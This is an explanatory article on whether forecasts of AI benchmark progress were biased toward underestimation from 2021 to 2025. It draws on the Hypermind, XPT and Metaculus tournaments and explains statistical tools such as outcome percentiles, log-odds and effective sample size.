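# Correcting AI capability forecasts for past underestimation of progress

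## What does it mean for an AI forecast to be biased?

An AI capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or of when they will first be able to do a given thing. Many such forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as competition mathematics problems or multiple-choice exams, on which researchers score AI systems. Between 2021 and 2025, most forecasters expected lower scores than AI systems reached. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent track records gave an average probability of only 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks. Whether it is sensible to adjust new forecasts from similar people toward faster progress depends on what kind of mistake the earlier forecasts contained, and bias is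 only one kind.

### What a forecast contains, and who makes it

A probabilistic forecast shows how sure the forecaster is, which a single predicted number does not. It gives a median, which the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, and an interval around it. For example, suppose a forecast for next year's score on a benchmark has a median of 60% and an 80% interval from 50% to 70%. The forecaster thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the score will be below 50% and a one-in-ten chance that it will be above 70%.

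Forecasts of dates have the same parts, but the date may be conditional on the event happening at all. In spring 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey, asked when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a tolerable cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, experts put the median at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, so these experts think it somewhat more likely than not that such a system won't exist by then.

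The same survey asked about a score, the longest "time horizon" that any AI system would reach by the end of 2026. The measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs a model about eight times on each of many tasks, records how long skilled people need for the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. LEAP asked about the 80% horizon, the shorter length at which the curve crosses 80%. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI system works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

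LEAP's experts gave a median of 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. The outcome of such a question can also be uncertain. METR's best estimate of the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Some of the apparent forecasting error on a question like this may therefore be measurement error.

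Several kinds of people make these forecasts. Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers chose for their strong records in earlier, mostly geopolitical, tournaments. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites research from 2015 in which they distinguished events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Domain experts know the technology but may have little practice with probabilities. Crowd platforms such as Metaculus pool the forecasts of many volunteers, and surveys collect answers from researchers or the public. AI systems now forecast too, and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a contest in which the ten best of them finished statistically level with ten professional forecasters. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review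 of five expert groups, judges none of them especially reliable on when general AI will arrive. It also finds that every group has shortened its estimate in recent years. These revisions suggest that the earlier estimates were too long, but they don't establish it, because the outcome isn't known yet and people can revise too far.

### Bias, noise and overconfidence

Forecast error is the outcome minus the median forecast. If the median was 60% and the score came in at 70%, the error is +10 percentage points, and a positive error means that the forecaster underestimated progress. For dates, the error is the median forecast minus the outcome, so that a positive error still means underestimation. A capability that arrives in 2031 after a median forecast of 2035 gives an error of +4 years. The error is negative when forecasters overestimate progress. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster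 expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that the actual figure was 0.01 million. The same group underestimated AI progress, so forecasters who are biased in one direction on one subject need not be biased the same way on another.

Three invented forecasters, each with five forecasts of benchmark scores, show how differently forecasts can go wrong.

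| Forecaster | Stated 80% interval | Errors (points) | Outcome percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | median ±12 | +11, +9, +10, +9, +11 | 88, 83, 86, 83, 88 |
| Ben | median ±12 | +11, −9, +7, −13, +4 | 88, 17, 77, 8, 67 |
| Cleo | median ±5 | +11, −9, +7, −13, +4 | over 99, 1, 96, under 1, 85 |

Ana's forecasts are biased because her errors are all positive, with an average of +10. If she had added ten points to every median, her errors would have been +1, −1, 0, −1 and +1.

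Ben's errors are about as large as Ana's, but they scatter around zero, so shifting all his forecasts by a constant would not improve them overall. If he had reacted to his first miss by raising his next forecast 11 points, his second error would have grown from −9 to −20. The average squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, which is 100 + 0.8 for Ana and 0 + 87.2 for Ben. A constant shift can remove only the first term.

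Cleo's medians and errors are the same as Ben's, but her intervals are too narrow. She said four in five outcomes would land within 5 points of her median, and only one of the five did. Intervals of ±12 points would have captured four of them and made her forecasts as well calibrated as Ben's, though her medians would have been no more accurate. Wider intervals would do little to correct Ana's forecasts, because even if she doubled them, every outcome would still fall on the same side of her median.

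Some of Ben's scatter may be bad judgement and some plain luck. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates the two with a game in which a researcher flips a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. With no further information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is too high every time. Another hears the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first flip, and says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. His answers average 25%, so he has no bias, but they vary for reasons unconnected with the outcome, which is what the paper means by noise. A third forecaster really does learn the first flip, and also says 50% or 0%. Her answers vary just as much as his, but they vary because she has real information about the outcome.

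Satopää and colleagues call separating bias from noise in a single event "difficult, arguably impossible", and attempting it requires many events. The main ways to reduce noise are getting better information and pooling forecasts, though pooling cannot remove a bias that the whole group shares. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 tournament, a group's median forecast was more accurate than individuals' forecasts by roughly one standard deviation.

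### Reading a run of percentiles

The last column of the table gives the outcome percentile, which is the probability the forecaster gave to results below the actual one. The figures are invented and assume bell-shaped forecasts. If a forecast has a median of 60% and an 80% interval from 50% to 70%, a score of 70% is at the 90th percentile. The percentile has no unit, so readers can compare a forecast in points with one in hours. Unlike the raw error, it also accounts for the forecaster's stated confidence.

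Statisticians call this measure the probability integral transform. If a forecaster's probabilities match the real chances, her percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 over many forecasts. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) lists the shapes that a chart of percentiles takes when the probabilities are wrong. If the forecasts are biased, the percentiles pile up towards one end and form a triangle. Intervals that are too narrow produce a U, with percentiles piled up at both ends, as Cleo's would be, and intervals that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. For dates the direction reverses, so a run of low percentiles means that things keep arriving early.

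All five outcomes in Ana's row fell inside her 80% intervals, so no single one would have counted as a surprise. But all five also landed above her 80th percentile, which is evidence of bias. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the chance of this happening with five independent outcomes is one in 3,125. The evidence is weaker if the outcomes are not independent. One strong new model can raise the scores on five benchmarks in the same month, and the five outcomes then count as something closer to one.

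Evenly spread percentiles do not prove that the individual forecasts are sound, either. Gneiting and colleagues discuss a forecaster who assigns each task at random to one of three students. The first always forecasts too high, the second always too low, and the third gives too wide a range. The pooled percentiles are almost perfectly even, although every forecast is wrong. A record that combines forecasts about AI benchmarks and climate technology could hide two opposite biases in the same way.

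### The same miss in different units

To correct a forecast by the size of past errors, forecasters must first choose a unit for measuring those errors, and the choice matters. Suppose the median forecast was 50% on one benchmark and the outcome was 60%, while on another the forecast was 88% and the outcome was 98%. Both forecasts were 10 percentage points too low. But AI systems failed 40% of tasks on the first benchmark instead of the expected 50%, and 2% on the second instead of the expected 12%, which is a sixfold difference.

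Log-odds reflect this. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.41, 88% becomes 1.99 and 98% becomes 3.89. The first error is then +0.41 and the second +1.90, more than four times as large. The scale also keeps corrected forecasts below 100%. Adding 10 points to a forecast of 95% gives 105%, whereas adding 0.41 in log-odds gives about 97%. The scale works less well near 100%, where the step from 98% to 99% counts for more than the step from 50% to 60%, and a few faulty benchmark questions can determine the result.

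To convert either error into years, we need to know how fast scores were rising. If scores on the first benchmark were rising 20 points a year, systems passed the 50% mark about six months before the forecast date, but at 5 points a year they passed it two years before. The pace may also change between the old forecasts and the new one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders must take the figure largely on trust. If the figure is right, a ten-point miss that equaled six months of progress at the old pace equals about three months at the new one.

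### Why the date matters

Errors in forecasts of dangerous capabilities should be measured in years. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in a developer's or government's safety framework, that triggers safeguards once a system reaches it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework if it can find previously unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems on its own, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for its coming model Astra, and about three weeks later announced that Astra had reached it. Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun to tighten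 security during development but still held back parts of the release for several weeks to build and test stronger protections.

Suppose another developer needs nine months to prepare its safeguards, and the median forecast is that a model will cross the threshold in 24 months. The developer plans to start in month 15 so that it finishes by then. If a model crosses the threshold in month 12, the work won't have begun, and the developer must either withhold the model for most of a year or use it without the safeguards. If the crossing happens in month 36, the safeguards are ready a year early, which costs money but probably does less harm. This difference in harm is a good reason to have the safeguards ready before the median date, but not to change the median itself. Someone who moves the forecast earlier out of caution and then also plans cautiously has accounted for the same risk twice.

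Suppose a panel's median forecast for a benchmark score a year from now is 70%, and its last five forecasts were too low by an average of 10 points. Leaving the forecast at 70% makes sense if the past errors were mostly luck, or if the panel has already learned from them and raised its forecasts. Moving it to 80% assumes a persistent bias that the panel hasn't corrected. A smaller adjustment, perhaps to 74%, requires an estimate of how much of the 10-point error will recur. If the forecast is instead a date for a dangerous capability, and there are no earlier forecasts of that kind to check, someone must also decide whether errors in forecasting benchmark scores are relevant at all.

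## How far did forecasters underestimate AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2025?

The evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress comes mostly from two tournaments. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of four benchmark scores from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. A year later the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which covered AI along with pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. In both tournaments, language models did better at mathematics and exams than forecasters had expected. But the errors varied widely in size, and on one of Steinhardt's benchmarks the forecast was too high.

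### The Hypermind forecasts of 2021

Steinhardt asked forecasters to predict the best score that any machine-learning system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH is a set of contest problems for which the system must produce the answer itself. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system recognises what is happening in short videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether an image classifier still gives the right label when a picture has been altered to fool it. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) explains that the highest credibly claimed score counted, as long as the system followed certain rules, such as not training on the test questions.

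The contest ran from August to the end of September 2021 and had 60 to 70 participants. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool spread over the four years, with more of the money for later dates. That is roughly $80 a person for each benchmark, or $20 a question. Participants gave a probability distribution for each score. The table compares the central value of their combined forecast for June 2022 with the outcome.

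| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Error (points) | Error (log-odds) | Where the outcome fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 | far upper tail, outside the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 | far upper tail, outside the 90% interval |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 | above the centre, in a plausible part of the range |
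| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 | below the centre, in a plausible part of the range |

MATH accounts for most of the average error. Across the four benchmarks, the forecasts were 11.6 points too low on average, but without MATH the figure is 3.0. Adding 11.6 points to every forecast would have made the MMLU forecast almost right but left the MATH forecast 26 points too low. It would also have put the forecasts about 9 points too high for Something Something v2 and about 15 points too high for adversarial CIFAR-10. Steinhardt found the slower-than-forecast progress on adversarial CIFAR-10 worrying because it suggested that AI systems were becoming more capable faster than they were becoming robust. One benchmark is weak evidence for that, but it shows that these forecasters did not underestimate progress on every benchmark.

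The MATH error was also partly due to timing. The best score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and it stayed at about 7% until 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. That day, Google published results for Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which scored 50.3%. If Google had published a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have been about six points too high. The underestimate would then have appeared a year later, because the forecast for June 2023 was only 21%.

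The forecasting error depends less on that coincidence when measured in years. Hypermind's forecasters expected MATH scores of 31% in June 2024 and 52% in June 2025, so a score of 50.3% came about three years earlier than they expected. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that their forecast of more than 50% by 2025 was a big update for him, because he had expected the problems to stay hard for some time. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have predicted even less progress than he did. Nobody had recorded such predictions in advance, so his evidence was anecdotal. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI systems could do.

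The contest paid $20 a question, which may not have been enough to get people's best work, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution participants could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who published his own predictions for the contest, later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the outcome without the limit. On MATH, he wrote that the score would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

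Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. They used software that let them draw any distribution they liked. Minerva's score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had given roughly a three-in-four chance that AI systems would still be below this level in 2026. The forecast was too low despite the better pay, better tools and more skilled forecasters.

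In the talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU for June 2023, although the MATH score fell within their range.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT was larger and more demanding. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reverses those two numbers, but the groups were close enough in size that the difference matters little. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each group of superforecasters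 later merged with a group of experts, and after a second round of debate everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Many questions concerned 2050 or 2100, too far away to reward accuracy, so it also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This method doesn't penalize a mistaken belief that everyone shares. The questions about AI benchmarks are valuable partly because forecasts could be checked against actual results within three years.

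Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views on the larger risks. The two groups also differed on AI benchmarks, so their results need separate treatment.

Participants forecast the best MATH and MMLU scores in 2024 and 2030, giving their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The median date was in July 2022 for first-stage forecasts and in October for final ones, so the tournament overlapped with the news about Minerva. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50.3%. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to foresee Minerva, but says some may have run out of time. The superforecasters had raised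 their forecasts considerably by the final stage. One participant took the Hypermind results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

The tournament's forecasts did not reflect everything its participants knew. One participant wrote, in a comment on Steinhardt's review, that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did. People with private information about coming models may be the best forecasters of benchmark scores, but they often have a duty not to use what they know.

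By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the following probabilities for what AI systems actually achieved.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
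| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the actual result at least twice the superforecasters' probability in every row. How serious the misses were depends on what these percentages mean, and the institute's summary does not define them. They must refer to a range of scores, because a forecast spread over many possible scores gives any exact score a probability close to zero. The most natural range is every score at least as high as the one AI systems reached. On that reading, the actual results fell at about the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' forecasts for MATH, the 93rd for MMLU and the 80th for QuALITY, and between the 56th and 79th percentiles of the experts' forecasts. Both groups therefore underestimated all three results, but every result fell within a 90% interval, and the experts' forecast for QuALITY was hardly a miss.

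Other figures for MATH suggest the experts did worse. Their median forecast for 2024 was about 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (Barnett, 2021), a Metaculus question, covered the best score by the end of 2024, which was 94.8%, about 15 points above the experts' median. That score was almost exactly at their 95th percentile, so they gave anything higher a probability of about 5%, compared with the institute's figure of 21.4%.

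Averaging could produce such a gap. If three in four experts gave a 5% chance to a score this high and the fourth gave 70%, the average would be about 21%, although the typical expert said 5%. The institute may also have counted a lower score as the outcome, because the best score on a benchmark depends on the rules. In August 2023, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. The best score Steinhardt had accepted for June of that year was 69.6%, and the Metaculus question excluded systems with access to a calculator. Anyone using this error to correct new forecasts needs to know which measure it is based on, because an outcome the typical expert gave 5% requires a bigger correction than one they gave 21%.

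### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The Olympiad question is easier to interpret because it concerned an event with a date. XPT forecasters predicted the year in which an AI system would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious mathematics competition for school pupils. In July 2025 OpenAI announced, in a post reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, that an experimental model had earned 35 of a possible 42 points, enough for gold. Google reported that a version of Gemini had also reached gold level, solving five of the six problems within the time limit.

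Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to a gold by then, and experts 8.6%. Both figures are much lower than the same groups' probabilities for the three benchmarks. One unexpectedly successful project is unlikely to explain this miss, since two companies reached the standard in the same month. On a similar Metaculus question, volunteers reportedly cut their estimate of the wait from about ten years to about seven after the MATH result in mid-2022. The actual wait was three years, so even the estimate they made after seeing evidence of faster progress was about four years too long.

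OpenAI called its system an experimental research model and said it did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. The public therefore learned of the achievement well before it could use a comparable system. A company's unreleased model could also cross a dangerous capability threshold before outsiders hear about it, so forecasters have to specify whether they are predicting when a model first has a capability, when the public learns of it, or when the public can use it.

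The XPT's forecasts of AI spending and computing costs also went wrong early. In its summary of the AI forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute noted that the superforecasters' prediction for the most expensive training run by 2024 was already inaccurate. The prediction must have been too low, because it failed before its date and a spending record can only rise. The amount of computation a dollar buys was also already outside the superforecasters' 90% interval.

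### Climate technology and simple rules

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The median expert also expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did, and was again further off than the median superforecaster.

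Experts forecast more technological progress than superforecasters in all of these cases, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Part of their advantage on the AI benchmarks may therefore have come from a general tendency to expect fast progress rather than from knowing more about language models. The comparison isn't enough to establish this, because the AI and climate experts were largely different people and it covers only two climate technologies. Still, the results are a reason not to apply one correction to all technology forecasts, since a shift toward faster progress would have made the hydrogen and carbon capture forecasts worse.

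The two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its third percentile.

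Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. According to the institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores, however, can rise quickly. A no-change forecast made after Minerva would have put the 2024 MATH score at about 50%, far below even the median expert's forecast of 80%. The published comparison pools all subjects, so it doesn't show whether extending trends would have worked better than human judgement on AI alone.

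The participants' median forecast did slightly better against the two rules than individual participants did. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat trend extrapolation.

Participants' accuracy on these short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with any of their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The institute's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

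### Benchmarks that no longer measure progress

The benchmarks in both tournaments are now outdated. *MATH 500*, a leaderboard for a shorter version of MATH from the AI testing company Vals AI, listed a best score of 96.4% in January 2026, with the next two models less than half a point behind. Vals AI had by then stopped running new models on it because the scores had saturated, meaning that they were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer separate strong models.

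Saturation also limits how far a forecast can be too low. When the best MATH score was 7%, a forecast could be 90 points too low, but once the best score is 95%, a forecaster who expects it to hold can be at most five points too low, however badly they understand AI progress. Shrinking errors on one benchmark are therefore weak evidence that forecasters have improved, unless errors also shrink in log-odds or on new benchmarks where scores still have room to rise.

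## How much independent evidence is there of a lasting bias?

Hypermind's four questions for June 2022 and the XPT's four AI questions give eight results. In seven of them, AI progressed faster than the median forecast of the crowd or the superforecasters. An unbiased forecaster's median is as likely to be too high as too low, so the chance of seven or more misses in this direction out of eight is 9 in 256, or 3.5%. That figure assumes the results are independent, but MATH and MMLU each appear in both tournaments, and six of the eight results depended on how quickly language models improved. All the large misses are among those six, while the two forecasts about images and video were nearly right.

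Having many forecasters doesn't make their errors independent. The XPT's participants were all forecasting one outcome, the best MATH score in 2024, so a single breakthrough could make them all wrong at once.

### Counting correlated misses

Statisticians account for correlated errors by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would estimate the average equally precisely. If n forecast errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1+(n−1)ρ)/n. For independent errors it would be σ²/n, so the effective sample size is n/(1+(n−1)ρ). Four questions whose forecast errors have a correlation of 0.7 therefore contain about as much information as 4/(1+3×0.7) ≈ 1.3 independent questions.

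If four errors average +10 points and have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the average is 5 points when the errors are independent. The average is then two standard errors from zero, which most people would take as fair evidence of bias. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, the standard error is 8.8 points, and an average of +10 could easily be luck. Asking more questions of the same kind hardly helps. Twenty of them have an effective sample size of 1.4, and the limit is 1/0.7, or 1.43, however many are asked.

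The correlation of 0.7 is an assumption, and the true value could be lower. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a survey that asked people at the turn of 2025 to forecast five benchmarks. It notes that performance on the five is quite correlated, perhaps because one underlying capability drives them all. But forecasters can allow for general progress, so their errors may be less correlated than the scores. The median forecast in that survey was 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark and 7 points too high on a programming benchmark. Even with a correlation of 0.3, four questions provide only as much evidence as 2.1 independent ones, so better evidence has to come from other subjects or years.

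### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

The largest collection of such evidence comes from a tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. It offered prize money and had 111 questions, with horizons of six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compares those outcomes with Metaculus's combined user forecast at the time each question closed.

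Prieto found the outcome percentile for every question, reversing the scale where a lower number meant faster progress. He then applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed percentiles and an even spread and gives the chance that luck would produce a gap that large. The test did not reject an even spread at the 5% level, so the 69 questions together show no evidence of bias, but the results differ when the questions are separated by subject.

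| Category | Typical question | Forecasts of progress | Possible special causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a machine-learning test | Too low | Most questions resolved before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out |
| Computing power | GPU performance per dollar, or the total capacity of the 500 fastest supercomputers | Too high | A temporary jump in GPU prices |
| Publications | Number of new preprints in a branch of machine learning | Too high | Conference deadlines, which affect six-month counts |
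| Economic indicators | Market value of certain technology companies | Slightly too high, but consistent with no bias | None identified |

Pooling the categories had hidden errors in opposite directions. Prieto's 95% confidence interval for the average percentile on benchmarks did not overlap with the intervals for computing power or publications, and overlapped with the one for economic indicators by only two percentage points. Prieto also regressed percentile on category, and all three other categories came out below benchmarks, with p-values under 0.01.

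These tests also assume independent questions, so the p-values are too small if one advance raised several scores. Thirty benchmark questions with a correlation of 0.3 between them would count as only about three independent ones. The same objection applies to the overestimates. Prieto attributed the biggest misses on computing power to high GPU prices, so several misses had the same cause. Those high prices probably came from pandemic supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners, and they have since ended.

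The results on benchmarks are still the best evidence of bias from this period, because they don't depend on MATH and MMLU and because Prieto found no last-minute result like Minerva's that would explain the misses. In the comments on *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus asked whether the pattern was a statistical artefact. Prieto replied that he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks so far, but he distinguished this from predicting that it would continue to do so.

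Much of the error in the tournament was not bias. Metaculus scores forecasts on a base-2 logarithmic scale by how much more probability they give the outcome than a flat distribution would. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, which means they gave the outcome about 1.6 times the flat distribution's probability. The average for all numerical questions on the site was 2.17, or 4.5 times. Mühlbacher thought the comparison a little unfair, since many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved. But the forecasts also show overconfidence. When a forecast was too optimistic about progress, the outcome was more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

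Eli Lifland, who came 15th, writes in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* that the tournament seemed mostly to test how well people could extend a trend and put a distribution around it. He thinks he forgot to allow for seasonal swings in paper counts. Mistakes like that are weak evidence of how forecasters view AI.

### Records without a clear direction

*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021), published two years before Prieto's analysis, found weak evidence of the opposite bias. Of the 64 resolved questions it examined, 41 asked whether some development would occur by a given date, always less than a year away. The typical forecaster's probabilities implied that about 17.5 of these developments would happen, but only 11 did. If the questions were independent and the probabilities right, the chance of 11 or fewer would be 2.5%. Dillon warned that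 the questions were probably correlated. With a correlation of just 0.1, 41 questions provide about as much information as eight independent ones, and the chance of so few developments rises to between 15% and 20%.

Another 16 of Dillon's questions had numerical answers. Eight outcomes showed faster progress than forecast and eight showed slower progress, so there was no bias. But 14 of the 16 outcomes fell outside the forecasters' middle 50% range, compared with the eight expected from calibrated forecasters, so the forecasters were overconfident.

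Other reviews of Metaculus add less evidence than their number suggests, because they share questions. Hobbhahn's *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far* (2022) examined 22 questions in the same four categories that Prieto used. Metaculus's own *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* covered 152 questions and found that the forecasts beat simple baselines, which concerns their accuracy more than the direction of their errors. Prieto also examined 34 resolved questions from an earlier Metaculus series, run in 2019 and 2020, that top forecasters and AI safety experts had answered. He found no evidence of bias, though there were too few questions to analyze those about benchmarks separately.

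A 2016 survey asked a different group of forecasters, AI researchers, when AI systems would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing simple Python code. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* judged in February 2023 that AI systems had achieved ten of the tasks, compared with about nine implied by the experts' median answers. The experts' Brier score, a measure of squared error on which lower is better, was 0.21. Correcting the forecasts toward faster progress by dividing every predicted time by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.29, while multiplying the times by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.26.

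The total is even, but the familiar pattern remains, with AI moving faster than the experts expected in text and code and slower in games and robotics. The scoring also understates what AI could do, because the survey asked what would be feasible if a leading laboratory tried, while the review counted only what someone had publicly done. For example, the experts gave a 90% chance that AI could beat people at the game Angry Birds by about 2022. This counted as a failure, probably because no laboratory had seriously tried. One commenter suspected that these earlier experts had been lucky, because researchers in the 2022 edition of the survey placed several tasks about five years away that ChatGPT managed within months.

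### How the choice of questions affects the errors

People who write forecasting questions tend to pick new, hard benchmarks, because nobody needs a forecast for a test that AI systems already pass. This pushes the average error toward underestimation, because the best score on a benchmark can only rise. Hypermind's MATH forecast for 2022 was only 5.8 points above the existing record, so it could have been at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87 points too low.

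Suppose ten benchmarks all start at 7%, and a forecaster gives each a median of 13%. Five stay at 7% and five jump to 50%. Her medians are well placed, because half the outcomes fall on each side, but her errors of −6 and +37 points average +15.5. Adding 15.5 points to her next median would make it worse. Outcome percentiles avoid this problem, which is a reason to give Prieto's results more weight than an average error in points.

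New benchmarks also attract effort. Lifland attributed his forecasting errors on MATH and MMLU partly to underestimating the easy improvements people would find once GPT-3 had made language models popular. He also thought he had paid too little attention to how quickly scores had risen on earlier language benchmarks such as SuperGLUE, where AI systems passed human performance in about a year and a half. If he is right, the forecasters made a real mistake about new language benchmarks, but it may not extend to older tests or other fields.

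The other selection effect arises because a question resolves on the best score anyone reports, which raises results on popular benchmarks. If ten laboratories have systems that would each score 60% on average, and chance typically shifts a single result by two points, the best of the ten will average about 63%. With fifty attempts, the best will average above 64%. Laboratories also tune their systems for tests that their customers watch. A forecaster who predicts the score of a typical good system, rather than that of the luckiest and best-tuned one, will forecast too low.

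The same rule lowers results on neglected benchmarks, because a score counts only if someone attempts the benchmark and publishes the result. Dillon found questions on which progress looked slow because apparently nobody had tried, and one on which a system had met the technical requirements but its makers hadn't submitted the work to a journal, as the question required. Forecasters can also allow too much for unreported scores. Many of those who underestimated the cybersecurity benchmark in the 2025 survey had expected laboratories to avoid reporting high scores that might bring scrutiny. Questions that ask for a date have a separate problem, because those about events that happen early resolve first.

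The forecasters knew the benchmarks and the rules when they answered, so neither effect excuses their errors. But a correction based on popular new benchmarks may be the wrong size for questions about what an ordinary system can do or about a skill that no laboratory is trying to improve.

### The older habit of expecting too much

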